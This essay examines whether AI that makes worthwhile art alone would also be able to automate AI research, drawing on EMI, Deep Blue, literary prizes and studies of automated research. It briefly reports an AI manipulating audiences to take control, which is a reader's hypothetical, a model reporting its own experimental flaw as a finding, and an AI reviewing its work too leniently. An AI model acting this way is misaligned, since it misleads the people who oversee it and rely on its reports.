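# Would an AI that can create worthwhile art on its own also be able to do AI research?

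## The question, its terms and its history in chess and music

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write stories, compose songs and run experiments on other AI systems, usually with people directing them. Forecasters ask what will happen as people direct them less. They also ask whether an AI that can make worthwhile novels, films or music on its own would arrive at about the same time as one that can do the work of AI researchers, and could therefore help build better AI. If whatever lets an AI write a good novel alone also lets it do AI research, then such novels are a sign that much faster change is near. If an AI can have the first ability without the second, readers could enjoy its novels for decades while people go on doing the research.

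### What the two milestones require

Autonomous creative output means finished works that people find worth having and that an AI makes from a short request, with no further human choosing, steering or editing. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI, from choosing a question to running experiments and judging results, without human researchers. The answer depends a good deal on how strictly one reads these terms, especially "autonomous" and "worthwhile".

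Someone might ask a music generator for a hundred songs, listen to them all and publish the best. That song may be good, but the listener has done part of a composer's job, because composers also discard their weaker work. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being worth hearing, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. A generator that fails 99% of the time will therefore seem fairly dependable to people who hear only the published songs.

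In some kinds of work a machine can do this sifting without a person. A checkable task is one whose result a computer can mark right or wrong, such as writing a formal proof or a program that has tests. A system can attempt a checkable task a hundred times and discard its failures. No such test exists for songs, so a system writing them alone needs its own judgement. AI research falls in between. A computer can measure whether a change to a model raised its score, but it has no test for whether the research question was worth pursuing.

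If a model writes a novel from a one-sentence request and no one edits the text, the work is plainly autonomous, but whether it is "worthwhile" is harder to settle. The person who requested it might enjoy reading it on a train, even if no stranger would pay for it and no critic would finish it. Someone who thinks that reader's enjoyment is enough will date the milestone years earlier than someone who requires critics' approval.

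Research tasks vary in a similar way. A model that is given a question, some code and a set amount of computing time, and then runs one experiment and reports the result, has done a task that a research assistant might do. A model that runs a research programme has to find the question, notice that an exciting result came from a bug, give up a line of work after two months, and decide at the end what to believe. Only running the programme meets the definition of automated AI research. The programme may also face a bottleneck, which is an input, such as computing power or experiment time, that limits progress however much thinking is available. Writing a novel takes less equipment.

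A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a system can do a given task to a given standard with a given reliability. The claim that an AI "can write songs" is too vague to be true or false until all three are specified. The generator above has crossed the threshold for writing one good song in a hundred, but it may be far below the threshold for nine in ten.

The question has become more pressing because of how developers now make AI models. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and software changes those numbers slightly after each prediction to improve the next one. The data includes novels, programs and scientific papers, and the model uses the same numbers to predict all of them. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model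 tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards attempts that score well. An automatic test can score checkable tasks, but essays and poems need ratings from people or from another model that imitates those ratings. Reinforcement learning can cause mode collapse, a loss of variety that makes a model's works resemble one another. This is a bigger problem for writing novels than for proving theorems, because the same theorem seldom has to be proved in a new way.

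Since one model now attempts both kinds of work, researchers can look for links between its abilities. One possible link is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Another is transfer, in which training or ability in one field improves performance in another. A model may still show jaggedness, meaning that it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look similar.

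### Tasks that would need a whole mind

Long before such models existed, computer scientists called a task "AI-complete" if they believed that solving it would take the full range of human intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term, and Erik Mueller used it in a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming programs, where he claimed that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve all the rest. The usual candidates included understanding language, seeing, and coping with unexpected events in the real world.

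Montalvo took the name from NP-completeness, a term in the mathematical theory of how hard problems are to compute. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given mileage. Finding a route may be very hard, but it is easy to add up the length of a proposed one. A problem A is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and if, for every other problem B in NP, there is a quick procedure that turns any instance of B into an instance of A with the same answer. A quick method for A therefore gives a quick method for every problem in NP.

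The analogy is loose, and it fails at the conversion f. Given f, anyone can use a solver for A as a sealed box, without knowing how it works. Nobody knows how to turn a question about poetry into a chess position, so a sealed box that plays chess is no use for poetry. A box that writes novels is a less clear case. One could ask it for a novel whose heroine invents a better way of training AI, with her code printed in full. But readers can love that book even if the code does not run, so a box that reliably pleases readers won't necessarily write code that works.

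In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy tried to formalize the definition of "AI-complete" by requiring that every AI problem be convertible into the AI-complete one. He proposed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, as the defining case. Conversion is at least plausible there, because the judge can bring any problem into the conversation. It is much less plausible for a novel or a symphony, so the claim that art is AI-complete has to rest on an empirical guess that any machine people could actually build to make good art would also be able to solve every other AI problem.

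Guesses of this sort have a mixed record. The computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that AI had managed nearly everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without it. Translation was once a standard candidate for AI-completeness. Large language models can now translate and do a great many other things, which fits the guess fairly well. Chess doesn't fit it, because the programs that mastered chess could do little else.

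### Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made predictions about computers in both chess and music.

Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's passage on chess. Hofstadter thought that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent and as moody as people. One might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." On this view, only a mind that could also do other things could perform at the highest level. People now make the same inference about novels and AI research.

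Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a direct counterexample. It searched enormous numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote after its first match against the world champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had won, but Davis already considered the prediction refuted. He pointed out that the machine had no concept of strategies or forks, and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce the next move. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov in a six-game rematch.

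Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter had been "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won the earlier match by stepping back from the game, working out the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. The rematch removed this evidence, but Davis had already written that even if a later program defeated this ability within chess, a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who cannot. That seems correct, and it implies that the chess result alone could not show which kind of reasoner had produced it.

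### EMI and the listening test

Hofstadter had been more emphatic about music. His later essay *Sounds Like Bach* repeats the claim from his 1979 book that it was "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to imagine that a cheap mass-produced music box might soon turn out pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written. He had argued in the book that a program that composed like that "would have to wander around the world on its own" and feel its way through life.

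David Cope (1941–2025), a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote the program that shook this belief. He was stuck on an opera commission in 1981 and began putting his musical ideas into code, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Howell Cope*. This work became Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. His early attempt at Bach followed hand-written rules of harmony, and after a year's work it composed hymns at the level of a C-grade second-year student, according to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*. Because the program never broke the rules, as Bach sometimes did, Cope spent months entering some 300 Bach chorales note by note so that software could extract both the habits and the exceptions.

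Hofstadter sums up the method as "chop up" and "reassemble". EMI cut the source pieces into fragments and joined them again under two constraints. Each voice had to flow from one fragment to the next much as voices do in the originals, and each fragment had to sit at a similar place in the whole piece. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece must fit its neighbours' edges and make sense in the picture. Cope added measures of how often a pattern of notes recurred in a composer's work, and labels for what a passage does, such as statement, preparation or consequent. In *Recombinant Music*, Cope traces the principle to the musical dice games of Haydn and Mozart, whose parts players could reassemble in many orders. Software added detail and speed. Pacific Standard describes Cope clicking a button, going out for a sandwich and coming back to 5,000 chorales.

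Hofstadter presided over the best-known test, at the University of Oregon in the autumn of 1997. George Johnson covered it for the New York Times, in a report that circulated online as *Silicon Bach* (1998). The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in Bach's manner: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience decided that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's.

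That experiment was small, with one audience and one piece from each composer, and other trials had less dramatic results. When Hofstadter played short two-voice pieces at his lectures, about two thirds of his listeners usually picked out the genuine Bach, compared with about half expected from guessing. But nearly all the composition and theory faculty at the Eastman School of Music took an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the Chopin for a computer's work. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him, but twenty or thirty seconds stopped making sense. Linda Burman-Hall, who had performed EMI's Mozart concerto, found EMI weaker at imitating less predictable composers such as Beethoven. So EMI's short pieces in a regular style could pass for a master's often enough to fool experts.

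Hofstadter took it seriously, and that autumn he organised a series of public symposia at Stanford. Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* gives their question as "Are computers approaching human-level creativity?" According to the archive entry *Musical Composition Part 7*, one session included a two-hour concert of unlabelled pieces by EMI and by human composers, with a vote. Hofstadter could not hold three beliefs at once: that moving music needs a mind that has lived, that EMI's music was moving, and that EMI had no such mind. In 1997 he still found some comfort in doubting EMI's music, since EMI borrowed its styles from people and had none of its own. In the later essay he gives more room to doubting that music needs such a mind, and he lists three causes for pessimism: that Chopin, or music, or the human mind might be "a lot shallower than I had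 ever thought".

He never concluded that EMI was intelligent. Neither did Cope, who told Radiolab's *Musical DNA* (2010) that the program was not in the slightest intelligent. But when asked whether computers were creative, Cope answered yes, "a million times yes". Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, quotes Cope's reason: "Creativity is simple; consciousness, intelligence, those are hard." Anyone who accepts that will not expect a machine that composes music to be much good at research.

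### Who did the choosing

Deep Blue and EMI show that an impressive product does not by itself prove general ability in whatever made it, since a narrow mechanism can produce an impressive chess move or short keyboard piece. Whether this also holds for works that an AI makes alone depends on how much of the work EMI did, and Cope did more of it than the concert programmes suggested.

A reporter for Engadget's *Switched on Bach* (2013) watched Cope have the program compose a chorale. He listened, complained that it ended on the wrong note, graded it C+ and ran the program again, and the new result also got a C+. He told Radiolab that he threw one of the first chorales into the bin because it sounded so bad, but retrieved it because something in it appealed to him, and it became one of his favourites. The Independent quotes him as saying that it would horrify him to hear someone else's EMI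 Mozart symphony and find it as good as his own, which suggests he didn't think the software did everything. He told Pacific Standard that computers are "wonderfully organized shovels" that deserve no credit for the hole. His next program, Emily Howell, relied on him even more openly. It offered musical phrases, he answered yes or no, and it adjusted the weights it gave to different patterns until there was a finished score.

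EMI does not meet the definition of autonomous creative output, because a person selected the sources and judged the results. Deep Blue chose its moves unaided during play, but chess is a checkable task, since the rules determine who has won. Neither was a machine that set itself an open-ended aim, judged its own drafts and revised them until they were good, so neither shows what else such a machine could do. Both also date from a time when programmers built each system for a single purpose.

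EMI's history also shows why "worthwhile" is hard to define. Pacific Standard reports that by 2004, well-known musicians were telling Cope they wanted to perform EMI's music but that the pieces were not "special" enough, because there were more than a thousand and the program could always produce more. He destroyed the program's databases. A chemistry professor who attended a concert whose notes didn't mention that Emily Howell was software called one of its pieces among the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later, he heard a recording of that concert at a lecture on the program and said he could tell at once that a computer had written the music. This story comes from Cope, who had an interest in it. In *Facing the Music*, Cope (1999) complains that listeners redefine their terms to avoid the risk of evaluating what they hear. He may be right about many of them, but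 a musician who wants a piece to be rare, or to come from a person, is not obviously making a mistake.

The current dispute is about systems that would do the choosing themselves. Some people hold that an AI able to finish a worthwhile novel or film alone must be able to plan, judge and revise over a long project, and that an AI with those abilities could also do AI research. They expect AI to reach both milestones at around the same time.

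Sceptics reply that art and research may require separate abilities, which machines could acquire many years apart, just as they learned to play chess well long before they could hold a conversation. Some add that general intelligence achieves little without data, experiments and time, so even an AI with a good researcher's skills might advance the field only slowly.

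## The argument that creative ability would carry over to AI research

The argument that one ability would bring the other with it usually takes up only a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To make a worthwhile novel, film or piece of music alone, an AI must plan over a long stretch of work, have original ideas, judge its own drafts and model other people's minds.
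2. These skills are general, so an AI that can use them on fiction can use them on other subjects.
3. AI research needs the same skills and little else.
4. Therefore an AI that can make such works alone can also do AI research.

The three premises together imply the conclusion, but someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats the three as independent, should think there is only about a 51% chance that all of them are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The conclusion is at least that likely, because it could also be true for some other reason. For example, companies might deliberately train the same models for both kinds of work.

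### Implication, timing and evidence

People who link the two milestones may be making a strict claim, a looser one about dates, or a modest one about evidence.

The strict claim is that any AI that can write good novels on its own can also do AI research. A single exception would refute it, and a developer could probably build one by training a model on literature with no programming in its data. Defenders therefore need to limit the claim to the general models that companies have reasons to build. This narrower claim would be false if a leading general model wrote novels that strangers chose to read but could not run a research programme, even with plenty of computing power and time.

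Someone could instead claim only that the two milestones will arrive within, say, two years of each other. A longer gap in either order would refute that. If AI systems took over AI research in 2028 and wrote their first worthwhile novels in 2035, the prediction about dates would be wrong, but the strict claim could still hold, because the AI novelist of 2035 might well be a capable researcher too.

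The modest claim is that a good novel written by an AI without help is evidence that automated AI research will arrive within two years. Suppose a forecaster gives that arrival a 25% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3, and thinks such a novel is three times as likely to appear if automated research is that near as if it is not. Seeing the novel triples the odds to 1 to 1, which raises the forecaster's estimate to 50%. If the novel were equally likely either way, the estimate would not change and the claim would be false. Nobody can observe this likelihood ratio directly, but researchers can check whether the models that write better fiction also do better research.

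Even if the modest claim is true, it may not be much use to specialists. They can test a model on research tasks, and once they have the results, they may learn nothing more about its research ability from a novel it wrote.

### Amodei's definition and an exchange about art

The best-known text to put novels and science side by side is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The essay describes a "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write "extremely good novels" and write difficult programs from scratch. It could also work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed, as a smart employee would.

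Amodei describes one machine that can both write novels and prove theorems. He does not argue that the first ability leads to the second, and a definition cannot show that they arrive together. He comes closer to an argument in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he repeats the definition and adds that when developers supply more computing power and training tasks, AI systems reliably improve at nearly every mental skill that anyone can measure. This is real support for thinking that abilities rise together, but it covers only skills that people can measure, and a program that has tests is far easier to measure than a novel.

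AI has already gained some of the abilities on Amodei's list without others. The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) observe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable pace. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

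A more direct version of the argument appeared in an online exchange about art. An essayist had imagined a television with a text box that makes a feature film from any request. People can only request what they already know they want, so the essayist advised human artists to be strange and make things like *Being John Malkovich*, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask for.

One reader objected that this advice overlooked an earlier problem. The reader compared it to conversations in the 1990s about how life might outlast the stars, among people who did not yet know how to survive old age. The reader argued that an AI able to produce a customised series as good as any human work, in an hour or less, could also design works to change what viewers do in the real world. Once such a system existed, the reader said, it would be in control, and human artists would have career problems only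 if people had somehow stayed in charge. The essayist agreed and said the advice was meant for the present and perhaps the next few years.

So the essayist and the reader hardly disagreed about the long run. The essayist's advice requires some years in which AI makes good popular art and people still run the world, and the reader gave no reason to rule those years out. The reader's imaginary AI is also far beyond the milestone of autonomous creative output. It matches the best human work on any request within the hour, whereas an AI that took a month to write one enjoyable thriller would already meet the milestone. The reader's AI gains its power by influencing an audience, which is a reason to worry about a very persuasive storyteller but does not show that the storyteller could find a better way to train a neural network.

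### How much a novel demands

Short works may require fairly little ability. EMI composed convincing keyboard pieces by recombining fragments, with David Cope choosing among the results, and a similar method now works for short prose. In *Thoughts while watching myself be automated*, the blogger Dynomight describes how an acquaintance set out to automate a series of very short pieces that Dynomight had been writing. The first machine-written ones weren't great, but they kept getting better as the acquaintance improved the instructions, switched models, generated a thousand times as many candidates, and added another AI to score them. This process took judgement but no long-range planning. Some of the judgement was human, since the acquaintance tuned the scoring AI after Dynomight had ranked earlier pieces by quality.

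Writing a novel this way is much harder. Suppose it has 30 chapters and a model has a 90% chance of writing each one well. All 30 will be good in about 4% of attempts (0.9 to the power of 30), so the model will write about 24 novels, or about 700 chapters, for every good one. If it can recognise a bad chapter and rewrite it before going on, it needs to write only about 33 chapters. Judging its own drafts cuts the work by a factor of about 20.

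The calculation assumes that a chapter's faults are visible before the later chapters are written, which is often untrue. A clue in chapter 3 may not turn out to be a mistake until chapter 28, and a writer avoids that by planning. A mystery writer must also keep track of what the reader suspects on every page, which takes some model of the reader's mind.

How original a model has to be depends on how much detail the request contains. Another reader of the essay on art pointed out that a paragraph holds far less information than a film. A model that turns a paragraph into a film must either pad out a thin story or contribute a lot of its own. It would have to invent the traumatised chimpanzee in *Being John Malkovich*, for example, if the request didn't mention it. The first premise is therefore fairly secure for novels and films made from a short request. It is weaker for music, because EMI's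 pieces moved people even though the program had no model of anybody's mind.

### Whether the skills are general

In early 2025 a blogger who had also written fiction challenged people who expected powerful AI within a few years. The blogger argued that if models would soon write extremely good novels, they should manage good blog posts first, since a post is short and only has to be somewhat new or interesting. Models were already impressive in mathematics, programming and expert knowledge, yet almost nobody chose to read their posts. Even on a forum where many people expected powerful AI soon, moderators usually removed them. The blogger doubted that a lack of data explained this, because models train on huge numbers of posts, and saw no reason why practice on mathematics and programming puzzles would make them better at blogging. The blogger was also unconvinced by the reply that automated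 researchers would solve the problem, and asked why such clever researchers weren't already good at blogging.

One person answered the blogger's puzzle by saying that a good post starts with finding something out, and that models had nothing to say. Another found this too mystical, since many popular posts summarise other people's work or come from some reading on a neglected subject, and a search procedure might produce both. A third said the missing step was recognising which of the things one has read is surprising. Researchers also need that skill when they decide which of fifty results deserves a closer look. If the third answer is right, the puzzle supports the argument that creative ability would carry over to research, because the same missing skill was holding back both kinds of work.

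But the puzzle also counts against the idea that skills develop together, because models became good at mathematics and code well before they could hold a reader's attention. This doesn't refute the strict claim that an AI with creative ability would also have research ability, since that claim allows research ability to come first. It does make it less likely that the two will arrive at nearly the same time.

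The puzzle is now somewhat weaker. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). From that one request, the model made a video using only code. Mollick thought the video was creative and playful, with a good twist ending, and comparable to the work of a human expert using the same method.

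Mollick's other trials went less smoothly. He asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, was accurate but joyless. The next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems' rhythm and word choice without taking into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each fault, which the model then fixed in minutes. He was unsure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

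If judging one's own work is a single general skill, models that lack it should make the same sort of mistake in art and in research. A little evidence suggests that they do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models both graphic design and research planning tasks at Epoch. Asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed in so much information that the chart communicated poorly. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test so little text that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A competent person would probably have noticed either problem by looking at the result. However, these are only two incidents, involving different models, so they only hint at a common cause.

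Other findings suggest that research ability consists of separate skills. Hall and Myers compared AI proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. OpenAI's figures for its own agents, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), are just as uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the same pattern across AI in general, with expert performance on many hard tasks and failure on others that most people find simple. If a model can be good at designing a study but poor at choosing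 what to study, skill with story plots is weak evidence that it can do either.

### A novel beside a research project

The premise that AI research needs a novelist's skills "and little else" could be wrong because research needs other skills too. Research could also need less than novel writing does, in which case AI systems might automate it long before they write good novels.

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI research is mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. A few ideas have changed the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But most of the time, he thinks, researchers take a system that works, enlarge it, fix what breaks and enlarge it again, or they rerun known experiments with different settings. AI systems can do much of that without being very creative.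 He doubts that they can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks they could still improve themselves, only more slowly. He put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

If Clark is right, most AI research requires less originality than writing a novel, and nobody should wait for good AI novels as a warning that AI can do that research. But he admits that it is not yet clear how much research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could bring about drastic technological change. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he says the weakest point in his case is that AI might automate only 99% of what scientific and technological progress needs. A novelist's skills could likewise cover nearly all of AI research but leave people with an essential part to do.

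The table sets the two kinds of work side by side.

| | A novel | An AI research project | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Months of a person's work, with late chapters that depend on early ones | Weeks or months, with late experiments that depend on early ones | Supports it |
| Originality | Readers want something they have not read before | Mostly variations on known methods, with rare new ideas that matter a great deal | Supports it in part |
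| Source of feedback | Readers' reactions, which are slow and conflicting | Automatic scores for many steps, expert opinion on the choice of question | Supports it for choosing questions, breaks it for the scored steps |
| Cost of a failed attempt | The cost of generating the text | The same, plus experiments that can cost thousands of dollars | Breaks it |
| Need for code and computing power | None beyond running the model | Working code and many specialised chips | Breaks it |
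| Who judges | Readers, who may care who the author is | Other researchers, and finally whether the method works | Breaks it |

Long creative projects and research projects have more in common than the weeks they take. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers and let it work alone. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article, the system handled the engineering well. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, kept going when a method failed, and reviewed its own work so leniently that its conclusions narrowed until they meant little. A novelist who could not abandon a failing plot would have similar trouble.

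AI research provides less clear feedback than its benchmark scores suggest. According to *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating safety research, people in many fields, even machine learning, struggle to verify the value of their work. Choosing a research question is much like choosing a subject for a novel, in that no automatic score can settle the choice.

Failure tends to be more expensive in AI research than in writing, where a person or a model can throw away a hundred openings for almost nothing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a new training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the published method's gains, and the experiments behind them used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A researcher has to guess which experiments are worth the money, and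 writing fiction gives no practice at that.

Still, money and chips may not be what limits current systems. Kapoor's system left much of its time and computing budget unused. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry a project from idea to finished paper, also reports that computing power was not the bottleneck, and adds that its automated reviewer should not be trusted in isolation. For now, AI systems doing research seem to fail largely because they lack judgement, which a novelist also needs. That helps the argument more than the table suggests, though equipment could become the main limit once judgement improves.

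Who judges the work affects when a milestone is reached more than the skills involved. Some readers stop reading a text as soon as they suspect that a machine wrote it. Others raise their standards as models improve. One participant in the discussion of blogging predicted that "blog post" might come to mean whatever people can't easily get from a model, and suggested comparing AI posts with human posts from a fixed year, such as 2020. Readers could therefore delay the creative milestone for years even if models had the ability, whereas a training method that works will keep working regardless of what anyone thinks of its inventor.

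### Easy like chess or hard like seeing

Donald Knuth observed that AI had mastered "thinking" before it could do what people do without thinking, but it is unclear which group research belongs to. In the mid-2010s, an online reading group considered activities that seem to need a lot of thought but nobody had tried very hard to automate, such as theorising about the world, winning political struggles and starting companies. These might be like board games, which proved manageable once programmers worked on them seriously, or they might depend on abilities like seeing, which people do without effort and machines took decades to acquire. The group also asked whether the remaining tasks would come easily once machines had vision and common sense. One participant noted that mathematics, programming and debugging, which resemble research, were still not automated even though they involve little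 contact with the physical world.

AI has since improved at programming much as it did at chess. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test built from real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% by spring 2026. It is still unclear whether AI can start a company. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would warn equipment sellers about coming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. The model estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

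Taste seems to work like perception. An editor often knows that a page is dull before they can explain why, and an experienced researcher can distrust a result in the same way. The argument is strongest if this kind of judgment is the hard part of both jobs, because an AI that acquired it for novels might also have acquired something that research needs.

In *On Jaggedness*, Coey doubts that such abilities will stay out of AI's reach. AI has steadily matched or overtaken people at skills that evolution favoured, such as recognising faces, producing language and working out what others think. Scientific reasoning, including a feel for promising directions, is plausibly another evolved skill, so Coey asks why it should be an exception. This is a good reply to the view that taste is in principle beyond machines, but it is less helpful for predicting when they will acquire it. Developers could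 train face recognition on millions of photographs labelled with names, but no comparable collection exists of research ideas labelled by how well they turned out. Hall and Myers cite an analysis in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Their own results on choosing questions are less encouraging, so how well AI does may depend on which part of taste one tests.

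Whether the two abilities arrive together may also depend on what companies decide to work on. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* predicts that the big AI companies will put considerable effort into training automated researchers despite the difficulty of judging their work. The blogger who asked about blogging saw no such push for fiction, and one person who replied thought there was little money in it. Even if taste in experiments and taste in stories are equally hard for a machine to learn, automated research could come years earlier because companies are paying for it.

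## What AI can now create without human help

By December 2026, AI had written short passages that many readers preferred to the work of trained writers, and some books containing a lot of AI text had sold tens of thousands of copies. But in most of the celebrated cases, a person had planned the work, picked the good parts or rewritten the bad ones. Prizes and sales figures don't show how much of this the person did.

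### Literary prizes

The Hoshi Shinichi award, run by the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei for fiction that draws on scientific thinking, is a good first test because AI systems may enter it. Nikkei requires only that a non-human entrant have a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact. According to Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), the 2026 award drew 2,107 entries, and the organisers counted 491 of them as partly AI-made, up from 93 of 1,657 a year earlier. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the Grand Prix winner.

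AI's role varied widely among the winning stories, according to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, an online list of prizes for works made with AI. In Shamizui's *Genome Tower*, the Grand Prix winner, AI apparently only invented the name of a fictional disease. En Shijima, who won with *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". For *Erinnerung*, ChatGPT produced the initial material. Rino Takinouchi then corrected confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the title and the ending, and added the passages on gene editing. The organisers did not count the fourth winner as AI-assisted.

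The figure "three winners out of four" therefore counts one invented name the same way as a machine-written draft. Takinouchi's repairs are the most informative part, since a story with broken logic would probably not have won. An earlier Hoshi entrant, Kamome Ashizawa, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. Most were largely machine-generated, but the one that won a prize in 2022 was mostly Ashizawa's own writing. Because this example involves only one writer and much older models, it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

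In a Slovak case from 2021, Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on 2,108 Slovak works. They selected from the poems it generated, edited them lightly and published them under the name Liza Gennart. The collection won Zlatá vlna, an annual prize for the best original book of Slovak poetry. GPT-2 could not have done AI research, yet it wrote poems that won a serious prize, with people choosing which ones the judges would see.

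Longer AI-made works have also won prizes. In 2025 a web novel about an office worker with a talent for tidying up won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in a fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said that generative AI had made a large majority of it. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that AlphaPolis then cancelled the printed edition and the manga adaptation. Of the prize winners, this novel is the closest to a long AI-made work that readers liked, although it is unclear how much the author planned, discarded or revised. Such unseen work can be substantial. AI produced the title, prose, illustrations and pen name for *The Land of Machine Memories*, which won a second prize in 2023, but Shen Yang, the Chinese professor behind it, used 66 rounds of prompting. That prize was also not very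 selective, since 90 of roughly 200 entries received awards.

Disputed cases are even harder to use as evidence. Thélyson Orélien's debut novel won the Prix du Roman Fnac in September 2026, and the organisers of the Prix Goncourt later removed it from their list after allegations that he had used AI. Orélien denied that a machine had generated any of its sentences. His Canadian publisher dropped him in October, saying it had confirmed that he used AI but still did not know how much.

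Three French technology entrepreneurs have announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction written in French with AI. Entries close on 30 November and the prize will be awarded in mid-December, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026), so there was no winner by 5 December. The organisers ask for manuscripts of 300,000 characters, around 50,000 words, which is the length of a short novel (Prix Pascal, 2026). Each entry needs a human author, so the prize will test what people and AI can write together. In their manifesto, the organisers write that an AI's ability to write a text "proves nothing" and that the prize rewards what an author achieves beyond it.

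### Blind comparisons with expert writers

Experiments, unlike prizes, can control what the person does. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

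The researchers then repeated the comparison after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. They kept the test passages out of the training data.

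The table shows how often each group picked the AI text. The figures for fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates, and those for prompted models are calculated from its published odds ratios.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |
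| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

After the AI was fine-tuned, experts judging style chose its text about three times as often as the human text. The odds ratio was much higher, at 8.16, because the study divides the odds of choosing the AI text (0.74/0.26, or about 2.85) by the odds of choosing the human text (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35).

Fine-tuning seems to have helped largely by removing habits that experts disliked, such as clichés. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning was also cheap, at a median of $81 per author.

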